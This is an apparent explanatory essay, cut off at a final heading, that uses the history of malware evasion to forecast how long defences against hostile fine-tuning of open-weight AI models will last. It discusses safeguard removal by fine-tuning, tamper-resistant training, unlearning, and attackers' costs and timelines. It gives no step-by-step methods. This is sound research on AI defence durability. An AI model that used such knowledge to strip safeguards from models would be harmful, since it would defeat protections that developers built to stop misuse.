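# How long will defences against hostile fine-tuning last? A forecast from the history of malware evasion

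## What are hostile fine-tuning and malware evasion, and what does it mean for a defence to last?

Hostile fine-tuning is extra training that makes an AI model do something its maker, or the owner of the data used, tried to prevent. Malware evasion is the practice of changing a malicious program so that security software no longer recognises it. In both cases a defender releases a protection, other people look for a way past it, and usually someone eventually finds one. Most defences against hostile fine-tuning are only a few years old, but malware authors have been trying to evade detectors since the late 1980s, so their history is a possible guide to how long the newer defences will last.

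### Malware and its detectors

Malware is software that acts against the owner of the machine it runs on, such as viruses, worms, spyware and ransomware. Antivirus software tries to find and stop it. The oldest method uses signatures, which are byte patterns that identify known malware. Analysts extract a signature from a captured sample and send it to customers' machines, where a scanner checks files for it. Heuristic detection, which reached the market at the end of 1987, flags unknown files using hand-written rules about suspicious structure or behaviour. One early rule caught programs that jumped straight to the end of their own file, which viruses of the time did and legitimate software did not. A learned detector is a classifier that derives its rules from large numbers of malicious and harmless examples. Its accuracy tends to fall as software appears that looks unlike those examples,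 a change in the data known as concept drift.

An attacker trying to evade any of these detectors can change almost everything about a program except its purpose. Ransomware that no longer locks files may well get past the scanner, but it earns the attacker nothing. The attacker's constraint is the part of an attack that can't be changed without defeating its purpose, and attacks on AI models have one too.

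### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language or image model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. Many companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and change its weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen data. Much fine-tuning is innocent; a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge notes, for example.

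The same procedure can remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning a model for harmful uses as one way to do this, along with deleting the code that blocks such uses and undoing the developer's safety training. The report says many users have neither the skill nor the incentive, so the concern is the few who are highly motivated. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

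An open-weight model's protections are also frozen defences, meaning that the developer cannot change them after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it could not recall the copies people had downloaded. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an imbalance in which the defender commits to a protection before release, and the attacker then examines the weights and decides how long to train.

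### Who defends, who attacks, and what counts as success

Data cloaking is a defence for people who don't own a model. The owner of some pictures makes small changes to them before putting them online, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. A face-recognition system might attach the wrong features to a name, or an image generator might learn a false version of a painter's style. The attacker is whoever collects the pictures and trains on them, possibly a company that regards this as ordinary engineering. The cloak succeeds if the resulting model can't do what the owner wanted to prevent, such as recognising the same face in a new photograph. The owner can use a better cloak on new pictures, but copies already in circulation keep the old one, so this is also a frozen defence.

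The company or laboratory that releases a model carries out tamper-resistant training. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in a model's weights survives later changes to those weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making the safeguard's removal take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. The attacker here is anyone who downloads the model. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable, so a model that answers dangerous questions in broken sentences would not qualify. Because of this constraint on the attacker, the developer can defend the model either by keeping it from learning the harmful behaviour or by ensuring that the attempt ruins its general capability. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing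 these defences, likewise includes retained capability in its definition of a successful attack, and it checks the model throughout the fine-tuning run instead of only before and after.

Developers can also target a model's knowledge instead of its behaviour. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model that already has it. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology with possible weapons uses and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The attacker, again anyone who has downloaded the model, tries to restore the missing knowledge rather than stop the model from refusing requests. Researchers usually measure this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for hazardous knowledge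 without containing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the defence is holding as long as an attacked model stays near that score. WMDP is a loose measure, however. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that its scores are sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has really lost a given category of weapons knowledge.

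### Two senses of lifespan

No defence can be permanent in either field. Fred Cohen, who coined the term "computer virus", showed in 1987 that no algorithm can perfectly detect all possible viruses. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any AI model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. We can still ask how long a defence lasts, and measure the answer in calendar time or in the effort an attacker needs to break it.

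Measured in calendar time, a defence's lifespan runs from its publication to its first public break, meaning the first published demonstration that it fails under conditions its makers said it would withstand. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claims that its method, TAR, resists fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. An attack that doesn't use fine-tuning might be just as useful to a criminal, but it would not refute that claim, so it would not count as a break. Qi and colleagues followed this rule when they re-tested TAR and a second method, using only the kinds of attack that each original paper had said it covered.

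Measured in effort, a defence's lifespan is the amount of work by an attacker that it can withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of household safes. A TL-15 safe holds out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. A buyer can see from the rating how much work a burglar would need to do to reach the contents, which for most purposes is more useful than an expiry date.

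For AI models, the units are training steps, tokens (the word fragments that make up training text) or money. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, though Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the filtering made recovery slow. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the price of those 10,000 steps at about $200. That low price is a reason to distrust step counts on their own. Casper and colleagues similarly note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure how much obtaining training data would slow an attacker. The cost of computing leaves out that work and the skill an attacker needs, although the forum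 post predicts that AI agents will take over much of the engineering.

Circumvention cost is the general term for what an attacker must spend to undo a safeguard and still have a useful model. Rosati and colleagues give a precise version, counted in updates. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ updates by an attack $A$, let $L$ be the model's average error on the material the attacker wants it to master, and let $\epsilon$ be the error at which the attacker is satisfied. The recovery time is

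$$\tau(A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

the first moment at which the expected error is low enough. If attackers can choose among many attacks, the model's resistance is the smallest $\tau(A)$ among them. Every recovery time that a researcher measures is therefore a ceiling on the true figure. When somebody tries a new attack on the same model, the best known time can fall or stay put, and it cannot rise. A defence that has survived a handful of attacks for 10,000 steps has shown that those attacks are slow.

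The time a defence goes unbroken can be a poor guide to how much money an attacker needs to break it, as an invented example shows. Suppose removing the ordinary safeguards from a kind of model takes $40 of computing. A student publishes defence A for it in January 2023, and nobody tries to break it for three years. A cautious developer might take the lack of a known break as a good sign, but the first person to try succeeds in an afternoon for $50. A famous laboratory publishes defence B, and a rival team breaks it within a month for $40,000. A lasted far longer, but it added only $10 to the attacker's bill, while B multiplied the bill by a thousand. Even on the day it was broken, B would still have stopped an attacker with $10,000 to spend. Qi and colleagues allow for cases like B, writing that the defences that failed in their tests may still raise costs for some adversaries.

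B's protection has a date on it all the same, because computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor $r$ each year, a circumvention cost $C$ reaches a budget $B$ after

$$\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}$$

years. The forum post works with two values of $r$, both from estimates by the research group Epoch AI: 1.4 for better hardware alone, and 4.2 for hardware together with better training methods. On those figures defence B would keep out the $10,000 attacker for about four years or for just under one. The spread is wide, and the post itself treats the faster rate as uncertain. Both figures may also flatter B, since a published break saves the next attacker the trouble of inventing it. To stay above $10,000 for three years at the faster rate, the post calculates, a safeguard would have to cost about $700,000 to break today. There is a ceiling too. No attacker will pay more to undo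 a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model from nothing, and that price is falling as well.

A lifespan in this second sense therefore means little unless we state the attacker's budget. Zloczower and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work on attacks against machine learning that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

### Why look to malware

Defences against hostile fine-tuning are too new for their own history to show how long they last on average. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen methods for protecting released models. The earliest dates from 2023, and twelve appeared in 2025 or later. Malware records go back decades. The testing institute AV-TEST had 28,613 distinct samples in its database in 1994, and counted almost 5.5 million new ones in 2007 alone. Most products, viruses and detection tests are dated, so the records show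 when a method worked and when it stopped working.

Malware authors have also had strong reasons to keep trying. Most public breaks of AI defences come from researchers, who can publish a result and move on. *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queens Race* (2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives a timeline of malware that starts with vandalism, including the Brain virus of 1986 and the Morris worm of 1988. Tools for controlling other people's computers follow by the early 2000s, then crimeware and weapons after 2010, among them the ransomware Cryptolocker and WannaCry. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, attributes much of the growth in malware to an underground economy in which attackers can easily make money from successful attacks. People with that sort of motive are the ones a developer has to worry about when releasing a model with dangerous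 knowledge.

Malware authors have faced several generations of defence. Signatures, heuristics and learned detectors all met broadly the same adversary, so we can compare how they fared. Antivirus companies constantly send out updates, but a frozen defence gets none, so the most relevant evidence is how detectors fared without updates. The historical record contains only malware that somebody eventually caught, so it probably makes detectors look a little better than they were.

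Nobody appears to have used malware history to publish a numerical forecast for these AI defences. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety training with cybersecurity but doesn't predict how long defences will last. The forum post does give numbers, but bases them on the falling price of computing. A forecast from malware has to combine public records of malware detection with public records of when researchers broke each AI defence and at what cost.

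## How did malware authors evade signatures and heuristics, and how quickly?

The first viruses to infect program files on the IBM PC made exact copies of themselves, so one signature could catch every copy of a virus. Scanning was also quick. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains that most viruses were under 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

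Antivirus defence was limited by researchers' time. *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, a chapter of a virus history from the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software, calculates that a researcher who needs a day to analyse each virus can analyse 250 a year, and one who needs an hour can analyse 2,000. About 1,000 viruses existed in December 1991, up from 200 or 300 a year earlier. Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 in November 1996, which would have taken one researcher forty years at a day each. Many were light edits of older viruses. Virus writers traded source code on electronic bulletin boards, and a newcomer could make a few simple changes to an existing virus and upload it as a new one.

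### Encrypted viruses

To defeat a byte pattern, an author must make the virus's bytes differ between copies without breaking it. An encrypted virus keeps its main body scrambled, alongside a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the infected program runs. Most such viruses use a new key for each infection, so the body looks different in every file. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) names Cascade as one of the first encrypted viruses for DOS, the PC operating system that preceded Windows.

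Defenders responded easily, by taking their signature from the virus's decryption routine instead of its body. The processor has to run this routine, so it can't be encrypted, and Cascade carried the same one into every file. According to Nachenberg, most of these routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough to recognise them. Such short signatures sometimes matched innocent programs, so defenders added a second check, in which the scanner tried a few simple decryption methods on a suspect file and looked for the known virus underneath.

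In 1997 Nachenberg wrote that encrypted viruses caused few problems for modern products. Yet *1986-1987 The Prologue*, the opening chapter of the Dr. Solomon history, lists Cascade among three early viruses that were still very common years later.

### Polymorphic viruses

A polymorphic virus varies the decryption routine as well. Mark Washburn wrote the first, 1260, by reworking a virus he had found printed in a book. The trade journal Virus Bulletin analysed it in March 1990 as "The Variable Virus". *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, also from the Dr. Solomon history, reports that the longest byte string shared by every copy was two bytes in Washburn's first few viruses and one byte in a later one. There are only 65,536 possible two-byte strings, so a scanner searching for one of them would raise false alarms constantly.

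To catch 1260, a programmer had to write an algorithm that tested whether the start of a file could be one of the virus's many possible decryption routines. Many vendors couldn't do this. They had been taking their signatures from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product, but 1260 had no signature string to copy. Two years after Washburn published his viruses, many products still missed them.

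Washburn's viruses spread poorly, so few customers noticed the gap. But Tequila, a polymorphic virus from Switzerland, began spreading in April 1991. The first few scanners detected it in May, but not all the major ones detected it reliably until September.

In January 1992 a Bulgarian author who called himself Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a ready-made component that could turn an ordinary virus into a polymorphic one. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, the Dr. Solomon chapter on that year, the better laboratories quickly shipped a detector that found between 90% and 99% of infected files, and followed it with one that found them all. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

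A miss rate of 10% is worse than it sounds. Suppose a user restores every flagged file from a clean backup. The missed copies stay on the disk and infect the restored files, and the scanner misses a tenth of those too. If every clean file catches the virus again in each round, and the scanner misses a fraction $m$ of the new infections, then the share of files carrying an undetectable copy after $n$ rounds is

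$$1-(1-m)^n.$$

With $m$ at 10%, the share passes 90% after 22 rounds. Even at 1%, it reaches 50% after 69 rounds. Meanwhile, the user sees fewer and fewer alarms and concludes that the virus is dying out.

The Mutation Engine itself did less damage than people feared. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (May 1992) reported that many scanners could not find the first virus built with it, but that the researcher Joe Wells had found a way to detect the engine instead of the individual virus. A scanner that could recognise one virus made with the engine could recognise nearly all of them, so other virus writers had little reason to use it, and only a dozen or two viruses ever did.

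New polymorphic engines kept appearing, and *1993 Polymorphics and Engines* describes their growing number as one of the main events of that year. In May 1994 Virus Bulletin reported that Pathogen, another highly polymorphic virus, was in the wild in Britain and that many vendors' software did not yet detect it. Four years after the 1260 virus, a sufficiently different polymorphic virus could still evade much of the antivirus software on the market when it first appeared.

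### Generic decryption

Antivirus companies struggled partly because they were still writing a separate detection program for each of the more complex polymorphic viruses. These programs took trained researchers a long time to write, slowed the scanner and produced false alarms. Generic decryption gave the companies one method for detecting most polymorphic viruses. It works because such a virus must decrypt itself before it can do anything, and the decrypted body is the same every time.

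The scanner runs a suspect file from its first instruction in an emulator, a simulated computer that keeps the file from affecting the real one. If the file carries a polymorphic virus, the virus decrypts its own body into the simulated memory. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that have changed, using ordinary signatures. It stops when it finds a match or reaches the time limit set by its designers.

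Nachenberg wrote that this technique let a researcher update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus within "minutes or hours instead of days or months". Several companies had adopted it in the two years before he wrote, so from roughly 1995. The industry had taken about five years from the appearance of the 1260 virus to find a technique that didn't have to be rebuilt for each virus.

The time limit is a weakness of this method. Five minutes of emulation per file would expose almost every polymorphic virus, but nobody would tolerate a scanner that slow. An emulator that stops after 15 instructions will miss a virus that begins with a stretch of do-nothing instructions. Nachenberg compared the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Similarly, a scanner that has found nothing so far can't always determine whether the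 file would have decrypted itself a moment later. He also conceded that the technique couldn't detect whole classes of polymorphic virus, and that these were potentially no harder to write than the existing ones.

With generic decryption, though, most viruses in circulation took less work to detect than to write. Nachenberg estimated that an elaborate mutation engine took weeks or even months to build. Four years later, Ször and Ferrie gave a similar figure for a new polymorphic virus, and added that bugs often kept the result from spreading. A researcher might need only a few minutes or a few days to deal with it. These figures are practitioners' impressions, not timings, and all three men worked for Symantec, which had an interest in appearing to have the problem under control. But even if we read their figures less favourably to the defender, say two weeks for the attacker and three days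 for the defender, the defender still needed much less time.

### Metamorphic viruses

Generic decryption depends on a constant body appearing in memory at some point. A metamorphic virus usually has nothing to decrypt, and it has no constant body because it rewrites its own code for each new generation, changing how the code looks but not what it does.

Ször and Ferrie date the main Windows examples, and signatures could still detect the first two. Regswap, from December 1998, kept its instructions but changed which of the processor's registers (small storage slots) they used, so a signature with a few blanks in it could still match. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines into any of 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, but search strings could still detect it. No search string worked against the Zperm family, which appeared in June 2000, either in the file or in memory.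 Zmist followed early in 2001 and mixed its code into that of the program it infected. Ször and Ferrie called it one of the most complex viruses ever written for a PC.

These dates are partly due to luck. DOS viruses were at their most complex in 1996, just as Windows was taking over, and virus writers then had to go back and learn basic infection techniques on the new system. During some of the years when generic decryption looked safe, the most capable virus writers were busy learning to infect Windows.

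Defenders responded by looking at what a virus did. A scanner could strip out the filler instructions and check the order of those that remained, or run the file in an emulator and watch for a characteristic series of requests to the operating system. Ször and Ferrie considered even Zmist a comparatively easy target for a scanner with the right tools, but many scanners lacked them. Virus Bulletin regularly included ACG, a DOS-era metamorphic virus, in its product tests, and most antivirus software still missed it from time to time. Some products could receive a new detection algorithm in a routine database update, while others needed a new version of the program, which might take several weeks or months to reach every platform.

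### How heuristics fared against new malware

No signature can be written until somebody has captured and analysed a sample. Heuristic rules are meant to detect malware before then, and malware authors evade them by avoiding anything the rules treat as suspicious, or by making the malware do nothing while a scanner is observing it. Ször and Ferrie mention viruses that replicate only on certain days, and one, Magistr, that infects nothing without an active internet connection. An emulator run on a Sunday may miss a virus that is active only from Monday to Friday. Ször and Ferrie concluded that heuristics could catch many viruses, but that some would always need their own detection routine.

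Vendors can't solve this just by making the rules stricter. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a typical rule flags any file that shows signs of concealing its code, and some legitimate software conceals its code too. False alarms were one reason vendors turned to classifiers trained on examples.

To find out how well heuristics work on unknown malware, a tester has to stop antivirus products from updating. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives used to do this regularly. Its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) froze the products on 1 March, disconnected them from their makers' servers, and used them to scan 4,138 new malware variants that had appeared around 2 March and were already common. The heuristic rules were only about a day old, so the test measures how well they worked when new.

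Detection rates ranged from 47% of the samples for AhnLab to 95% for Qihoo. Qihoo also wrongly flagged 149 harmless files, the most of any product. Kaspersky detected 90% of the samples with 9 false alarms, and Microsoft detected 77% with none. AhnLab raised 64 false alarms despite its low detection rate, so caution about flagging files doesn't alone explain a low score.

Eleven vendors also asked AV-Comparatives to run the samples their scanners had missed, to see whether behaviour blocking would stop them. PC Tools' score rose from 53% to 82% and BitDefender's from 82% to 97%, but behaviour blocking added little in at least half the products. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) used 1,200 samples and counted scanning and behaviour blocking together. Scores ranged from 57% to 98%, similar to the combined scores of 51% to 97% two years earlier, although the samples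 and some of the products had changed.

The weaker products might have done poorly even with an internet connection. In June 2012, three months after the freeze, some products that relied heavily on their makers' servers still missed many of the samples.

### How quickly products catch up when they can update

Two research groups have tracked malware samples over time using VirusTotal, an online service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. Botacin and colleagues collected malware from a worldwide exchange and an incident response team in Brazil between August 2017 and December 2018. They selected samples new to VirusTotal and had it scan them daily for 30 days, with updated definitions each time.

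On the first day, more than half the Windows programs evaded every engine. In the worldwide set, at least one engine detected 55% of samples within four days, but that share took until day 23 to reach about 65%. It reached 100% on day 29, which means little because the researchers counted only samples that some engine detected by the end of the month. The slow rise is also hard to reconcile with another comparison in the paper, where detection rates on the first and last days differ by up to 10%. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less reliable than the general finding that some samples went undetected for weeks.

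More than half the samples also lost at least one detection during the month, when an engine that had flagged the file stopped doing so. Over 90% of these samples had regained their earlier level of detection by the end of the month. Botacin and colleagues suspect that vendors were adjusting aggressive heuristics. Whatever the cause, an update can remove protection, and on one day users became vulnerable to 4% of the threats in the worldwide set.

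In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) followed 1,500 recent malware samples for 90 days from 21 November 2023. On the first day, about 64% of engines on average flagged a given sample. The average rose to almost 69% within 30 days, then stayed flat for the remaining two months. The researchers observe that most engines rely on blacklists of known malware, and suggest that vendors do most of their updating in the first month after a sample appears.

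People had submitted these samples between 10 and 17 November, so every one was at least four days old at the first scan. The study would therefore have missed any quick reaction by vendors in the first few days. An engine that had not flagged a sample after a month was unlikely to do so in the next two months, perhaps because its maker had moved on to newer malware.

Detection rates also varied widely between malware families. In a larger set of 635,000 samples, an average of 72% of engines detected a file from the Emotet family, against 39% for Sload. Detection of Sload improved over time, but not enough for it to be widely recognised, and detection of the Valyria family did not visibly improve. Detection also varied widely between engines. Nine of the 87 engines detected on average more than 95% of samples from the twenty most common families, while the median engine detected 72%. An attacker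 who knows which product a victim uses may therefore face a much weaker or much stronger defence than the averages suggest.

### The newest tests

Recent results look better, at least for older malware. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered twenty fully updated consumer products in March 2026. The 10,000 samples were at least a month old, because the laboratory had stopped collecting them at the beginning of February. Without an internet connection, the products detected 91.2% of samples on average, and the weakest detected 56.1%. With a connection, the average was 96.8%. After the testers ran the samples that the scans had missed, the products had stopped 99.79%, leaving about 21 infections. The products also raised an average of 14 false alarms each.

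Comparing the 91.2% with the 2012 scores doesn't show that rules now last longer, because the 2012 test used rules older than the malware, while vendors in 2026 had had a month to study it. The gap between the offline and online figures shows how much protection now depends on a live connection. For Panda, the weakest product offline, the connection raised detection from 56.1% to 88.2%. AV-Comparatives adds that keeping some rules on the vendor's servers stops malware authors from adapting to them quickly, since they can't study those rules on their own machines.

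Ten of the twenty products used engines from Bitdefender, Avira or Avast. A method that evades one of these engines may therefore evade three or four products.

KAIST CSRC, a cybersecurity research centre in South Korea, obtained much lower figures in results from March 2026. It tested nine consumer products every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, each time on a random selection of malware from the preceding three months. The average detection rate at download rose from around 50% in 2024 to over 70% in 2025. It reached about 90% for ransomware and executable files but stayed near 50% for malicious documents. The detection rate once the malware was running was less than half the rate at download.

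Differences in the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. AV-Comparatives chose widespread malware and credited a product for stopping it at any stage, while KAIST sampled malware at random and reported each stage separately. Vendors presumably prioritise the malware that most of their customers encounter, so a rare or new sample has a better chance of getting past a product than the 99.79% implies.

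### One signature, one product, one method

How long signatures and heuristics lasted depends on whether we mean a single signature, one product's set of rules or the whole method. These lifespans differ by orders of magnitude.

A single signature can fail within hours if a malware author is trying to evade it. Even in 1991, an author only had to make a few edits and upload the result. A string taken from one file infected by a polymorphic virus may fail to match the next infected file. The signature will still match the old file, but that is useful only while somebody is spreading that file.

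By late 2025, roughly half (by size) of the signatures that the free antivirus engine ClamAV had been adding without limit since 2002 were no longer worth distributing. ClamAV (2025) announced in November that it would retire signatures that no longer matched malware in its own and its partners' data, and restore any that became relevant again. The two main signature files shrank from 225 megabytes in September to about 107 after the change in December. The announcement doesn't give the ages of the retired signatures, so we can't calculate an average lifespan from it.

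One product's rules last longer, because a good rule covers malware that its author has never seen. Still, the products frozen in the 2012 test missed between 5% and 53% of malware that appeared about a day later. AV-Comparatives attributed that year's relatively high scores partly to the short collection period, which implies that rules a few weeks old would have done worse. A new technique can defeat a product's rules much more thoroughly. Tequila got past every scanner for some weeks and past at least one major scanner for up to five months. Weeks to months seems a fair estimate of how long a set of rules stays useful without updates, though none of these tests kept a product frozen for a year.

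Whole detection methods have lasted for years or decades, depending on what counts as the end. Scanning files for fixed strings began in the second half of the 1980s, and the 1260 virus defeated it in 1990. Generic decryption came into use around 1995, and by 2000 the Zperm virus left it nothing constant to find. Each method therefore lasted about three to five years before its first public break, and generic decryption arguably less, because Nachenberg already knew of exceptions in 1997.

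Both methods remained useful long afterwards. Most of the engines that Haq and colleagues examined still relied on lists of known malware more than thirty years after the 1260 virus. One reason is that most malware authors never used the best evasion available to them. In 1997, Nachenberg still described polymorphic viruses as a small minority. The other reason is that vendors kept adding new signatures as the old ones failed. A scanner last updated in 1990 would have been nearly useless within a few years.

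## How long do learned malware detectors stay accurate?

A learned detector can recognise some malware that no analyst has examined, so we might expect it to outlast a list of signatures. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained an Android detector once and tested it on four years of new apps without retraining it. Its accuracy held for about nine months and had roughly halved by the third year. Other detectors and datasets give quite different figures, and for a long time published scores showed little sign of decline.

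### How a learned detector works, and why it ages

Somebody building a learned detector first decides which facts about a program it will consider. DREBIN, an Android detector from 2014 that researchers still use for comparison, looks at features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Each feature is either present or absent, so an app becomes a long row of ones and zeros. A training algorithm then goes through thousands of apps already labelled malicious or harmless, and gives each feature a weight. For a new app with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the score is

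$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i,$$

and the detector raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Features that are common in malware and rare elsewhere get large positive weights. The apps that Kan and colleagues used had more than two million different features between them, but DREBIN did about as well with only the 10,000 most heavily weighted. Neural networks and collections of decision trees combine features in more complicated ways, but they too learn from labelled examples and stop learning when training ends.

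Software keeps changing after a detector is trained. Malware authors create new families, Google adds functions to Android, and ordinary developers adopt practices that used to be typical of malware. *SEED* (2026) describes concept drift in harmless programs as well as malicious ones, so an ageing detector can both miss malware and flag harmless programs.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each feature pointed towards malware or harmless software in the training data, and whether it still pointed the same way in the next batch of programs. In periods when fewer features did, detectors usually scored worse. The correlation was 0.72 for Windows programs and 0.58 for Android apps.

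### Drift and deliberate evasion

Someone who writes a new kind of spyware contributes to concept drift even if they don't know the detector exists. In deliberate evasion, an attacker alters a program to lower the score the detector gives it, which can work on the day the detector is released. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had got most of the known malware it tried past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a learned detector.

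Studies of drift can't fully separate the two. They use dated collections of real malware, and some of those samples look new because their writers were trying to evade an antivirus product. But hardly anyone had a reason to evade the academic detectors in these studies, so those detectors probably lost accuracy more slowly than a detector would if attackers were studying it.

### Why the published scores were so high

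By 2018, researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. The score was usually F1, which combines recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The first version of *TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), traced these scores to two faults in how researchers tested their detectors. One was mishandling the apps' dates. Researchers commonly shuffled all their apps, trained on nine tenths of them and tested on the rest, repeating this until every app had been tested. A detector could therefore learn from the 2016 members of a malware family and then be tested on its 2014 members. In real use, it would have to recognise new families without later examples to learn from. Some researchers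 also took their harmless apps and their malware from different years, so a detector could score well by telling the years apart.

The other fault was that the test sets contained too much malware. Estimates of the malicious share of Android apps at the time ran from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. The best published score for MaMaDroid, another well-known detector, came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

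A detector's F1 score depends partly on how much of the test set is malware. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, so its precision is 64% and its F1 is 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector catches 720 and raises only 5 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

Pendlebury and colleagues re-tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, so that every test app was newer than the training apps. The table below gives the F1 scores, and each malware percentage is the share of malware in both the training and test sets.

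| Dates | Malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| In order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors would still have scored respectably if only one fault had been corrected, which may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long. The corrected test also reversed their ranking. MaMaDroid had the higher published score, but its performance fell fastest, perhaps because it relied on patterns in the training data that soon went out of date. A neural network using DREBIN's features did best over the two years, scoring 0.64.

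Over the two years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Its users would have seen few extra false alarms to warn them that it was failing.

### Measuring the decline

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a way to summarise a detector's performance over time, which they called Area Under Time, or AUT. If $f(k)$ is the detector's score in period $k$, and there are $N$ periods, then

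$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}.$$

The AUT averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. For example, monthly scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 give averages of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so the AUT is 0.75. A detector that never made an error would have an AUT of 1.

A detector that scored 0.75 every month would also have an AUT of 0.75, so AUT over the whole period doesn't show when a detector stopped being useful. Kan and colleagues report scores for shorter periods, using a larger collection of 259,230 apps. They again trained on apps from 2014, but tested on apps from 2015 to 2018. DREBIN's AUT in the four successive years was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. Its quarterly AUT stayed between 0.74 and 0.75 for the first three quarters, then fell to 0.62 in the fourth and 0.50 in the fifth. It later made partial recoveries, including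 one to 0.55 just before the final quarter of the fourth year, when it fell to 0.14. A user who needed an F1 of at least 0.7 would have had to replace the detector within a year.

The neural network, now called DeepDrebin, held up a little better in the second year but had lost that advantage by the third. Over all four years, DREBIN scored 0.50 and DeepDrebin scored 0.49. The longer test therefore removed most of the evidence that neural networks age more slowly.

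Kan and colleagues found less drift outside Android. A detector trained on three months of Windows programs from EMBER, a public collection, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A PDF malware detector scored 0.97, but over only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows itself does. But they counted a Windows program as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it, which probably left out the harder cases.

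Minnei and colleagues used 1.5 million files from the same collection and got a much worse result. They trained on a single month and set the detector to flag at most 1% of harmless programs. Without retraining, its average F1 over the following months was 0.66, against 0.91 with full retraining. Some of this decline was artificial, because EMBER's makers deliberately chose harder-to-detect malware for the 2018 part of the collection. Windows detectors may still age more slowly than Android ones, but these two studies don't establish by how much.

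### The same years, but different apps

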